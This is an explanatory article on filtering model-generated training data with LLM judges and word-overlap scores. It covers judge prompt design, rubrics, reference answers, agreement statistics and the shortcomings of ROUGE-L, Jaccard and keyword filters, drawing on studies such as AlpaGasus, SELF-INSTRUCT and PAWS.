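# Filtering AI-generated training data with an LLM judge and keyword overlap, and the biases of LLM judges

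## Generated training data and the need to filter it

Much of the text that developers use to train language models now comes from other language models. A strong model writes thousands or millions of example questions and answers, and a second pass filters out those unfit for training. This filter commonly uses two scores. The first is a language model's rating of each example for accuracy and relevance. The second is the number of words or required features that the example shares with a text or list it should match. Both scores take little effort to produce, but both are sometimes wrong, and the resulting mistakes end up in the training set.

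Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge there. The pre-trained model is good at continuing a document but much less good at following a request, so developers fine-tune it on a far smaller set of pairs, each with an instruction and a response of the kind they want. This is usually called instruction tuning when the instructions cover many sorts of task. Fine-tuning makes the response more probable given the instruction. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, followed common practice for a family of Japanese models and counted only the words of the response towards the error that training reduces. This procedure doesn't check whether a response is true, so it makes an answer with the wrong tax rate more probable just as it does a correct one.

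Good training pairs are scarce. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on cheaper data generation, attributes the scarcity to privacy rules, the need for experts, and cost. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) adds that many existing collections hold only a few thousand examples, while others rewrite academic exercises using a small number of templates. A model can generate many more examples. Liu and colleagues wrote 2,243 school mathematics problems by hand, asked gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model with downloadable weights) for a hundred variants of each, and had about 150,000 problems left after removing the failures.

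A model that generates training data can produce faulty examples. Section 857 of the German Civil Code provides that possession passes to the heir. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, gave a model provisions like this one and had it write questions and answers for training a legal assistant. A usable pair would ask what happens to a person's possession when they die and answer, citing section 857, that it passes to the heir. A faulty answer might add that the heir must first obtain a court certificate, which is false and appears nowhere in the provision. A question might be off topic, such as one about inheritance tax. A pair might repeat an earlier one in other words, or the output might break off halfway through, so that no program can read it. *ErrEval* (2026) distinguishes ten such faults in machine-written questions, from spelling errors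 to copying large parts of the source passage.

The harm from bad pairs varies. Bashir and colleagues trained two student models on simple, unfiltered pairs and tested them on open questions about legal web documents. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.0 to 35.4 percent correct after training, while Gemma 3 12B rose from 38.7 to 41.8 percent. Both models improved by more than 12 points with a second dataset, which was filtered and had questions of graded difficulty. Because its questions were also generated differently, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filter.

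### From prompt to student

The work runs in a fixed order.

1. The developer prompts the generator, the model that writes the examples. The prompt usually contains some source material, a description of the questions wanted and an output format.
2. A program collects the output and splits it into candidates: examples that the filter has not yet accepted or rejected.
3. One or more checks score each candidate. Often one of them is a judge, a language model whose prompt states the criteria and asks for a score or a verdict.
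4. The program compares each score with a threshold, the score a candidate must reach to stay in, and drops whatever falls short.
5. The developer trains the student on what remains.

In the German project, the judge received one provision and up to five pairs at a time, with instructions to use only that text. It answered yes or no for each pair and gave a one-sentence reason. It was to reject pairs that contained an unsupported claim, asked a vague question or were near-duplicates. Of 31,777 candidates, 23,905 passed. Bashir and colleagues point out that filtering can only remove pairs. If the generator writes dull questions, filtering leaves fewer of them but can't add variety, which has to come from the prompts.

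In practice, pipelines run simple mechanical checks before those that need more computation. Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026), in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, generated instructions about Japanese finance, removed very short ones and near-duplicates by comparing word sequences, expanded the rest into conversations, and only then used an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues first discarded every sample in which the model's reasoning and final answer were not in their proper fields, a check that needs no language model.

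One model can fill more than one of the roles of generator, judge and student. In both of these Japanese projects, gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers and then graded them. Licences can limit which models are available for these roles. Liu and colleagues refused to build training data with models whose terms restrict the use of their outputs, which ruled out OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Other developers deliberately separate the roles. According to a comment in a sample configuration for *CuratorKIT* (2026), a software library that packages the whole sequence, a separate judge avoids "self-leniency".

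### Scores, thresholds and errors

A judge can score one candidate at a time (pointwise scoring) or compare two and pick the better one or declare a tie (pairwise comparison). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes, so a threshold tuned for one judge may not suit its successor. Pairwise verdicts are steadier, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. The 31,777 German candidates would form about 505 million pairs, nearly all of them pointless comparisons between answers to different questions.

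Filters therefore mostly score pointwise. Pairs are most useful when a developer has several answers to the same instruction, but even then the judge may score each answer separately. For a later training stage that needs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, had the judge score each from 1 to 10, and paired the highest with the lowest. For ordinary helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2.

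When a judge scores several criteria, the rule for combining the scores matters as much as the threshold. Okochi and colleagues averaged the scores, while Liu and colleagues required 5 out of 5 on each of accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. Suppose a candidate gets 2 for accuracy and 5 for the other four. Its average is 4.4, which clears a threshold of 4, so a fluent wrong answer goes into the training set. Requiring 5 on every criterion excludes such an answer, but only if the judge's accuracy score reflects the error.

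How many answers a perfect-score rule removes depends on how freely the judge gives perfect scores. Liu and colleagues took 105,120 prompts from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks. After every stage of filtering, they kept 95,585 (91 percent) of the answers that gpt-oss-120b wrote at its highest reasoning setting. At the lowest setting, they kept 71 percent, and for one set of mathematics problems, only 54 percent.

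To tell whether the filter kept the right candidates, someone has to establish which ones were good, because survival rates measure only the share that it kept. The table below uses invented figures for a hundred candidates that a careful human has also checked.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rejected by the filter | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

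Filter precision is the share of kept candidates that are good, here 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Filter recall is the share of good candidates that the filter keeps, here 45 out of 60, or 0.75. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. If only 20 candidates passed the higher threshold and all were good, precision would be 1.00 and recall 0.33.

Because a generator can always write more candidates, a filter can favour precision alone as long as the good candidates it discards resemble the ones it keeps. The German figures give some reason to check this. The judge rejected 17 percent of the simplest questions, 26 percent of those phrased as a client might put them, and 37 percent of those that applied a provision to a short story. Bashir and colleagues describe the rejections as concentrated in the two easier levels, where paraphrases accumulate, but this is true only of the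 raw counts, not the rates. The generator may have made more mistakes on the harder questions, or the judge may have failed to recognise good answers to them; the counts are consistent with both explanations. At the hardest level, which combines several provisions, all 441 candidates passed, which could mean either that the questions were flawless or that the judge could not find their flaws.

One way to check a judge against people is to measure agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. In the invented table, filter and human agree on 80 of the 100 candidates. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.60. Kappa was also lower than raw agreement in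 *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), where two rounds of human labelling on 150 examples agreed 88 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.73.

Data that LLM judges and human experts agree is better may not be more useful for its purpose. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) describes four versions of a question-and-answer collection, which four language-model judges and six human experts ranked in the same order. The higher-ranked versions did not improve retrieval accuracy when a system looked up its answers in them.

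### From word overlap to model judges

Counting shared words is the older of the two checks. From the early 2000s, researchers in machine translation and summarisation scored a system's output by the word sequences it shared with a human-written reference text. The general term for this is lexical overlap, and the best-known scores are BLEU and ROUGE. Model-written instructions came into use around 2022, when Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, had GPT-3 write some 52,000 instructions and trained GPT-3 on the resulting data. An expert checked 200 of the items and found only 54 percent valid in every part.

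Researchers began using models as graders in 2023. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which chatbot answer was better on open questions, where overlap scores are of little use because there is no single reference answer. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. This figure is not corrected for chance, and it measures agreement about which answer people prefer, not whether an example will teach a student model something true. Developers still adopted the method for training data.

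By 2026, it was routine to generate training data and then filter it. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, used an entirely synthetic set of task records to train its Palmyra x6 model after pre-training. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), each record had to pass structural checks, then a model that verified whether the task had succeeded, then a panel of two judges that could keep it, remove it or send it for rewriting. Okochi and colleagues ended up with 1.44 million finance examples, and training on them raised a student model's score on a Japanese finance benchmark from 66.9 to 69.6. Their baseline was the official model without this training, so the comparison measures the effect of the data as a whole, not of the judge alone.

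FineInstructions (Patel et al.) starts with about 18 million templates, made by removing the specifics from real users' queries. A retrieval step matches each web document with templates that the document can both fill in and answer. A 3-billion-parameter generator then completes the question and writes an answer, at least 80 percent of which must be copied from the document. Finally, Flow Judge, an off-the-shelf judge with 3.8 billion parameters, scores each question and answer pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps only pairs that score 4 or 5. A 1 means the answer is irrelevant, and a 5 means it addresses the query without padding. The accuracy of the answers depends largely on the copying rule, and copied text repeats any errors in the web page.

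The procedure yielded more than a billion pairs, enough to train students of 1.8 billion parameters without ordinary pre-training. Patel and colleagues also trained students on pairs that the judge had not checked. On the larger of their two source collections, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answers of the student trained on judged pairs 61.4 percent of the time. On a second benchmark, where a model grades answers out of 10, judging the pairs raised the score from 3.6 to 3.9. On MixEval, where the grading model has the correct answer, the score barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.0 percent.

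The results for the smaller collection, of 23 billion tokens, were less clear. The MixEval score rose from 30.1 to 31.7 percent, but the score on its harder version fell from 20.2 to 19.2 percent, and the student trained on judged data won only 46.5 percent of direct comparisons. Patel and colleagues conclude that judging improves performance overall. In the larger run, though, the improvement appears only when a language model grades without a reference answer, which is also how the filter chose the data.

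## What a judge's accuracy and relevance scores mean

Precision and recall depend on which candidates count as good, and most filters look for accuracy and relevance. A candidate is accurate if its content is true or, in a labelling task, if its label is correct. It is relevant if its answer addresses its own question and the whole candidate fits the developer's description of the dataset.

Suppose a developer wants questions and answers about the planets to train a tutor for schoolchildren, and the generator writes these four candidates.

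| Question | Answer | Accurate? | Answers its question? | Belongs in the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does Mars look red? | "Is because iron in soil, it rust." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which planet is the hottest? | "Mercury is the hottest planet, because it orbits closest to the Sun and receives the most sunlight." | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra." | Yes | Yes | No |
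| How long does Neptune take to orbit the Sun? | "Neptune is the eighth planet, and astronomers discovered it in 1846." | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer about Mercury is relevant but false, since Venus is hotter because its thick atmosphere traps heat. The pair about Canberra is true but off topic. The answer about Neptune is true and on topic, but it does not answer the question.

Fluency is how well an answer is written, regardless of whether it is true. The false answer about Mercury is fluent and the correct one about Mars is not, so a judge that raises its accuracy scores for good prose could keep the false one. Helpfulness is how useful an answer is to the person who asked. It depends on accuracy and relevance, but also on detail, tone and format. "Canberra" would help someone who wanted to know the capital of Australia, but it would be useless in a dataset about planets.

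An accuracy score also depends on what the judge checks the answer against. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a program that was asked which actor played Marty McFly in the *Back to the Future* films. It answered "Michael J. Fox" and got no credit, because the benchmark's official answer was "Michael Andrew Fox", another name for the same person. An answer can also match its source text and still be false, if the source is wrong. A judge that receives neither an official answer nor a source can rely only on what it learned in training.

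### The parts of a judge prompt

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) filters training data with a short judge prompt. The prompt contains an instruction, any accompanying input and a response. ChatGPT must rate the response from 0 to 5 for one quality, in this case accuracy, with the score alone on the first line and an explanation on the next. Longer judge prompts also specify criteria, a scale, the order of score and explanation, and an output format.

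The criterion is the single word "accuracy", with no definition, and ChatGPT's explanations show that it counted detail as part of accuracy. One response defined a bicameral legislature as a legislative body with two separate chambers. ChatGPT called it accurate but suggested adding examples, and gave it a 4. A list of seven crops grown in California also received a 4, on the grounds that California grows many others, although the instruction had asked for at least seven. Both scores are below the 4.5 that Chen and colleagues required, while a list of non-alcoholic drinks that included milkshakes twice received 4.5 and passed.

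The scale has no description of what each number means. ChatGPT gave a 2 to an answer it described as completely inaccurate, so it is unclear what would have earned a 0. It gave a 2.5 to a response that contained no answer, explaining that 2.5 was the average of a completely inaccurate and a completely accurate response. Judges also divide the scale differently. ChatGPT used half points, while Claude 2, which Chen and colleagues tried as an alternative judge, used only whole points. A threshold of 4.5 therefore admits scores of 4.5 and 5 from ChatGPT but only 5 from Claude 2.

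A rubric, a written description of what earns each mark, can make a judge's scores less arbitrary. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between a judge's grades and those of human experts was 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one, out of a maximum of 1. Someone without financial expertise wrote the grading prompt, so the rubric may have helped by supplying expert knowledge as well as structure.

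The order of score and explanation matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the score comes first, the explanation cannot change it and may merely justify it. If the explanation comes first, the model can work through a calculation or compare two claims before it gives a score. The order may matter less for models that reason at length before they produce visible output, since they may do much of this work before the score in either format.

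Developers have used both orders. In *FinReflectKG*, a project that extracts facts from company filings and evaluates them, the judge gives its verdict and then justifies it, as part of a protocol meant to limit biases such as leniency and reliance on outside knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had their judges write out reasoning steps first. They also ran each judgement five times and took the majority verdict, which reduces the effect of chance.

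The output format lets a program find the score. Many current prompts require JSON, a text format with named fields, and forbid any text outside it. This is harder for small models. Krumdick and colleagues dropped Gemma 2 2B as a judge because it too often failed to produce the required format. A filter also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts, because silently discarding those candidates would reject them for the judge's mistake.

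### A single accuracy score

Chen and colleagues applied their prompt to Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples with responses from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They looked at the distribution of ChatGPT's scores and chose a threshold of 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, just under 18 percent. They trained two sizes of LLaMA, a Meta model, on these examples and called the resulting models AlpaGasus.

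GPT-4 compared the AlpaGasus models' answers with those of students trained on all of Alpaca, using 730 prompts from four test sets. It compared each pair of answers in both orders. The AlpaGasus models did better on all four test sets, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes, compared with 80 minutes with all of Alpaca.

That comparison changes the size of the dataset as well as its quality, so Chen and colleagues also trained students on about 9,000 examples drawn at random from Alpaca. The students trained on ChatGPT's selection also outperformed those trained on the random examples, which is stronger evidence that the scores had identified useful examples. A looser threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and the student trained on them beat the one trained on the full set on only two of the four test sets.

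Human raters also preferred AlpaGasus, the student trained on the filtered data, to the student trained on the full set. Three participants compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, 40 from each test set, with each comparison decided by majority vote. AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Because the participants did not compare it with a student trained on a random selection, we can't separate the effect of the judge from that of a smaller dataset. The participants considered completeness and coherence as well as accuracy and relevance.

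Results were more mixed on benchmarks with fixed answers. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DROP tests reading comprehension, HumanEval tests programming, and MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

| Student and training data | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9k | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, filtered 9k | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
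| 7B, full 52k | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 13B, random 9k | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B, filtered 9k | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, full 52k | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

The filtered selection scored higher than the random one on every benchmark, at both sizes. It also scored higher than the full set on three benchmarks, but by less than 0.8 points each time, and it scored lower on MMLU, by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger. MMLU tests broad factual knowledge, where an accuracy filter might be expected to help most. The filter may have removed many correct facts because the responses containing them gave little detail. It also removed a larger share of the coding examples than of the rest.

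Chen and colleagues then replaced "accuracy" with "helpfulness" in the same prompt. A student trained on the roughly 2,000 examples selected this way beat the one trained on the full set on three of the four test sets. So the advantage of filtered data did not depend on asking about accuracy. ChatGPT may have been picking out generally good responses, whichever quality the prompt named.

### Summed marks and separate axes

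One remedy is to score each quality separately and add up the scores. Meta's Synthetic Data Kit, a set of tools for generating and filtering training data, has a rubric that does this. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *DKL* to give up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for how useful the pair is for training a model. The judge writes a short explanation for each criterion, then gives the four scores and their total out of 10.

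A sum has the same weakness as an average, because a pair could score zero for accuracy and still pass a threshold of 7. Bhushan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only pairs that scored 10 out of 10, but their filter also rejects a pair that loses a single mark for clarity or usefulness.

The rubric is meant for both training data and test questions, but here the filter was used only to clean test questions about two IBM technical manuals. Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. Filtering cut the first set from 425 pairs to 313 and the second from 2,269 to 1,554.

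Three experts also examined 50 pairs from each set, and together they found 24 that were vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The filter removed about 71 percent of these. This result provides little evidence about accuracy, because the experts were looking for badly formed pairs, not false ones. The published examples of rejected pairs have faults that a reader can see without opening the manual. For instance, one answer gives a program's memory and processor use as "Not specified".

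The judge could not check answers against the manual, because its prompt includes only the question and the answer. Yet the rubric defines relevance as relevance to the content. A well-written pair about the wrong product could receive full marks for relevance, and a false command could receive full marks for accuracy unless Llama had already learned the right one.

The filter probably also removed good pairs. The experts rejected 18 percent of their sample from the first manual, while the filter removed 26 percent of the whole set. If the sample was typical and the filter caught 71 percent of the bad pairs in the whole set, as it did in the sample, about half of its rejections were mistakes. A sample of 50 is too small to estimate that share reliably.

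Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) work at Adaption, which sells a service for generating datasets from a written description. In *Invent a Dataset*, their judge receives the description and one candidate, and returns separate scores from 0 to 10 for relevance, the quality of the prompt (the question or instruction) and the quality of the completion (the answer). It also returns a yes or no on whether the candidate belongs in the dataset, with a reason of at most 30 words.

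The judge sets the relevance score using a ranked list of conditions. A candidate on the wrong topic or in the wrong language can get no more than 2. One that breaks an explicit constraint, such as a required format, can get no more than 3. If the prompt is unusable, for example because it refers to an attached file that does not exist, the limit is 4. A candidate must meet every condition in full to score 7 or more. In an example that Singh and colleagues give the judge, a candidate for a customer-support dataset calls the mitochondria "the powerhouse of the cell". This candidate should score 1 or 2, although the statement is true.

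A comparison of generators shows why separate scores are useful. Singh and colleagues had Adaption's service and five other models each write 5,000 examples for eight datasets. Claude Opus 5 averaged 8.86 for relevance and 6.76 for quality, which combines the scores for prompt and completion. Adaption's service averaged 7.47 for relevance and 7.90 for quality. The mean of the two scores is similar for both, 7.81 for Claude and 7.69 for Adaption, and hides their opposite weaknesses. A developer could ask Claude for richer questions and filter Adaption's examples more strictly for topic. Adaption wrote the rubric and sells one of the products compared, so the quality ranking deserves some caution.

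Completion quality combines accuracy with depth, organisation and the treatment of exceptions, and no axis measures accuracy alone. A factually correct answer that covers the main points but lacks depth scores between 3 and 5, unless the dataset's description asked for short answers. A developer who set the threshold at 6 to keep out errors would therefore also lose many plain, correct answers.

Singh and colleagues use a stricter second prompt to rank the answers of trained student models. It requires any answer with a factual error to rank below every correct answer, whatever its other merits. A filter can apply the same priority by making accuracy a separate pass-or-fail test. *FinReflectKG* does something similar, with separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether an extracted fact is faithful to its source, whether it is precise and whether it is relevant.

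### Judging with and without a reference

A separate accuracy score still depends on the judge's ability to find errors. If the judge would also answer that Mercury is the hottest planet, a better rubric will not help it reject that false answer.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this objection into a simple model for questions with one right answer. A judge without a reference is assumed to work out its own answer, which is correct with probability *c*, and its verdict depends on whether the candidate agrees. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the *k* − 1 wrong options. If it accepts a candidate exactly when the two answers match, then:

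- it accepts a correct candidate with probability *c*;
- it accepts a wrong candidate with probability (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1).

With four options and a *c* of 0.7, the judge accepts 70 percent of correct candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, 60 of which are correct, it would keep 42 correct and 4 wrong, for a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.70. At a *c* of 0.4, it would keep 24 correct and 8 wrong, and precision would fall to 0.75. At 0.25, the judge is guessing and accepts a quarter of both groups, so its verdicts contain no information. Recall equals *c* in this model, so a filter loses most of the correct candidates on the questions where the judge is least accurate.

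The model overstates how well the judge performs because it assumes that the judge's errors are spread evenly and are independent of the candidate's. Real errors tend to cluster on plausible answers, as with Mercury. If the generator and the judge make the same mistake, the judge will accept it. This is a particular risk when one LLM fills both roles, as gpt-oss-120b did in the two Japanese projects.

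In another respect, the model underestimates judges, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A judge that cannot factorise a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. It can also notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing which of the conflicting statements is true. *Competence, Not Accuracy* limits its claim to judges that work without a rubric or outside evidence.

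Krumdick and colleagues tested the objection. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, one of the test sets that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person.

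Without a correct reference, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference cut its kappa in pairwise comparisons from 0.86 to 0.16. A human-written reference improved every judge in both pointwise and pairwise tests. With one, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better than GPT-4o did without a reference.

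The effect of the reference depended on its content. Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

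A model can therefore write the reference if someone checks it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

These judges all date from 2024, but newer models also mark more accurately when given a reference solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared the marks of five models with human marks on 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. With the official solution, every judge's average error fell, from 13.1 to 8.3 percent of the available marks for GPT-5.2, from 12.0 to 6.5 percent for Claude, and only from 11.2 to 10.1 percent for Grok. The stronger models' errors were fairly small to begin with, so there was less room for a reference to help than with GPT-4o on questions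 beyond its ability.

A false solution made the marks much less accurate but affected the judges' ranking of the answers less. Gemini's rank correlation with the human markers was 0.85 without a solution and 0.74 with a false one. A mostly preserved ranking doesn't help a filter much, because a filter compares each mark with a fixed threshold. If a false reference lowers the marks of all the correct answers, they can all fall below the threshold even though they still rank above the worst answers.

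A judge that follows a false reference is, in a sense, doing what it is supposed to do. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines the ideal judge as one that follows its instructions and decides by the reference it is given. Accuracy then means agreement with the reference. A metric that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used to compare judges explicitly measures this agreement. A model rates how well the answer matches the reference as 0, 2 or 4, then rates it again using a second prompt that presents the two texts in the opposite order. The score is the average of the two ratings divided by 4, so an answer rated 4 and 2 scores 0.75.

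Bhushan and colleagues used a second judge to mark their student models' answers against the official ones. It had to check that each answer contained everything essential in the official answer, with the same commands and web addresses. They tested this judge on answers from Mistral 7B Instruct before any of the new training. It agreed with the human majority on 84 percent of the answers Mistral gave without retrieved passages and 97 percent of those it gave with them. Their filter had no reference answer to compare against, because it was checking the official answers themselves.

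Most filters for generated data are in the same position. If the developer already had a verified answer to every question, there would be less need to generate any. Human answers to a sample of the questions can help correct a judge, but only to a point. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit for the related task of estimating a whole model's accuracy. When the judge is no more accurate than that model, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

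A source text is often the most practical substitute. When the generator works from a document, the filter can give the judge the same document, as Bashir and colleagues did with provisions of the German Civil Code. The judge then compares two texts instead of recalling the law, and an invented requirement for a court certificate stands out because the provision does not mention it. The verdict shows only whether the answer is faithful to that document, so a true answer that relies on a different provision would fail, and one that repeats an error in the document would pass.

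Yuan and Qian let the judge search for evidence. Their generator writes new training questions aimed at a model's recent failures, and a second model with search tools accepts or rejects each one. For questions based on Wikipedia, this verifier checks the passages behind each answer and can search the whole encyclopedia for more. It accepts only questions that are valid for the task and test the intended weakness, so in effect it checks accuracy and relevance separately. Searching takes more computation than a single scoring prompt, and the verifier can still misread a passage or miss the relevant one.

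## What shared words and required features can measure

Counting the words a candidate shares with another text takes almost no compute and always gives the same score, whereas an LLM judge needs a model call for every candidate and can give different verdicts on different runs. But the score only measures how similar the wording is. Whether similarity is good or bad depends on which text the candidate is compared with.

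| Question | Compared with | High overlap is | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate a near-copy of another? | Candidates already kept | Bad | Jaccard similarity or ROUGE-L |
| Does it contain what the developer asked for? | A list of required keywords or features | Good | Feature coverage |
| Does its source support it? | The source text | Good, up to a point | Token precision |
| Does it repeat a test question? | The test sets | Bad | Shared word sequences |

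In their early work on generated instructions, Wang and colleagues rejected a new instruction if its ROUGE-L with an existing one was too high. They also used ROUGE-L to compare the trained student's answers with reference answers, and here a higher score was better. Training raised the student's score from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100.

The formulas are short. Jaccard similarity compares two sets, such as the distinct words in two sentences, and divides the number of items in both by the number in either:

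J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Feature coverage looks only at the developer's list:

coverage = required features present / features required

A candidate with three of four required keywords scores 0.75, however much else it contains. Token precision starts from the candidate instead:

token precision = candidate tokens that also occur in the source / all candidate tokens

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Let *L* be the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and let *m* and *n* be the lengths of the two texts. Recall is *L*/*m* and precision is *L*/*n*. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, simplifies to:

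ROUGE-L F1 = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

### Near-copies

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that reads case notes and reports whether a veteran is on probation. The generator writes "The veteran is on probation until June" (7 words) and "The veteran is not on probation" (6 words). ROUGE-L can skip over "not", so both sentences contain the sequence "the veteran is on probation" and *L* is 5. F1 is 10/13, or about 0.77, so a duplicate filter set at 0.7 drops whichever sentence comes second. But the classifier needs both, because a pair with such similar wording and opposite labels is a good way to teach it that "not" matters.

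The threshold of 0.7 comes from Wang and colleagues. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks as a starting pool. At each step, they gave GPT-3 a list of eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L with every existing instruction was below 0.7. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each instruction.

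Other rules removed instructions that were too long or too short, and those with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", which usually meant a task that a text-only model could not do. The program also dropped exact duplicates, outputs that merely repeated the input, and examples with the same input but different outputs. This last rule finds contradictions without needing a known correct answer, but it can also remove good answers to open-ended requests. The remaining set of roughly 52,000 instructions and 82,439 worked examples cost about $600 to generate.

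Wang and colleagues applied the 0.7 rule to instructions, not to their inputs, so they could have kept both sentences about the veteran as inputs to a single instruction, "Decide whether this person is on probation." The problem arises when a developer applies the same threshold to whole candidates, especially short ones.

In the expert audit of 200 items, the instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases and the input suited it in 79 percent, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58 percent. The ROUGE-L rule could not have caught most of these faults, because it wasn't applied to the outputs. When a newer model, InstructGPT, rewrote all the outputs, the student trained on the new version did 10 percent better in human evaluation. Every instruction had passed the overlap rule, yet the gain from adding more of the original data had almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions,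 so different wording evidently didn't guarantee that an instruction would improve the student much.

How often texts with high word overlap mean the same thing depends on where they come from. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, started with pairs of questions from the website Quora. Among roughly 1,000 pairs that used exactly the same words, only 20 percent differed in meaning, so a filter that treated all of these pairs as duplicates would be right 80 percent of the time.

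Zhang and colleagues then made harder pairs by swapping words within a sentence. "Flights from New York to Florida" became "Flights from Florida to New York", and "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Human raters found that 67 percent of the swapped Quora pairs and 88 percent of the swapped Wikipedia pairs differed in meaning. Every swapped pair has a word-level Jaccard similarity of 1.0. If a developer wants to teach a student about negation or direction and asks a generator for small variations on an example, the output may resemble these swapped pairs more than ordinary questions.

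ROUGE-L does better because it depends on word order, but it isn't reliable. The two flight requests have four of their six words in the same order, so F1 is 0.67 and a filter set at 0.7 keeps both. Another pair consists of "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" and the same sentence with the two names exchanged. These have six of their eight words in the same order, so F1 is 0.75 and the filter drops one. The second pair scores higher because it has more unchanged words around the names.

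Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers on these pairs. One that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words was right on 83.2 percent of ordinary Quora pairs and 29.0 percent of the harder ones. Training it on about 12,000 harder pairs raised the second figure only to 30.0 percent. A program that called every pair a paraphrase would have done about as well, because about 31 percent of the harder pairs were true paraphrases. With the same training, BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads words in context, rose from 33.5 to 85.0 percent on the harder pairs, so the differences in meaning could be learned, but not from local word counts.

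Some duplicate filters compare characters instead of words. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) cleaned a collection of about 270,000 prompts that Russian-speaking users had sent to chatbots. They removed repeats within a conversation using a fuzzy string score with a threshold of 95. Then they computed a hash, a short code that is the same for identical text, from the first and last 200 characters of each prompt and removed prompts whose code had already appeared. After these steps, a safety filter and a length limit, 181,000 prompts remained. Such a hash is fast to compute, but it can miss a copy if one letter near the beginning has changed, and it gives the same code to two long prompts that differ only in the middle.

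### Required keywords and features

Alpaca, the dataset that ChatGPT later scored for accuracy, was built using a version of Wang and colleagues' method with a longer list of forbidden words. Its script, *generate instruction*, rejects any instruction that contains one of 18 words or phrases, including "map", "draw", "plot", "music" and "go to". It matches whole words regardless of their sense, so it rejects "Summarise the plot of Hamlet" and "Write a short poem about music", although a text-only model can do both. It accepts "Describe the photo below" because "photo" is not on the list. The script also drops instructions of three words or fewer, such as "Summarise this paragraph".

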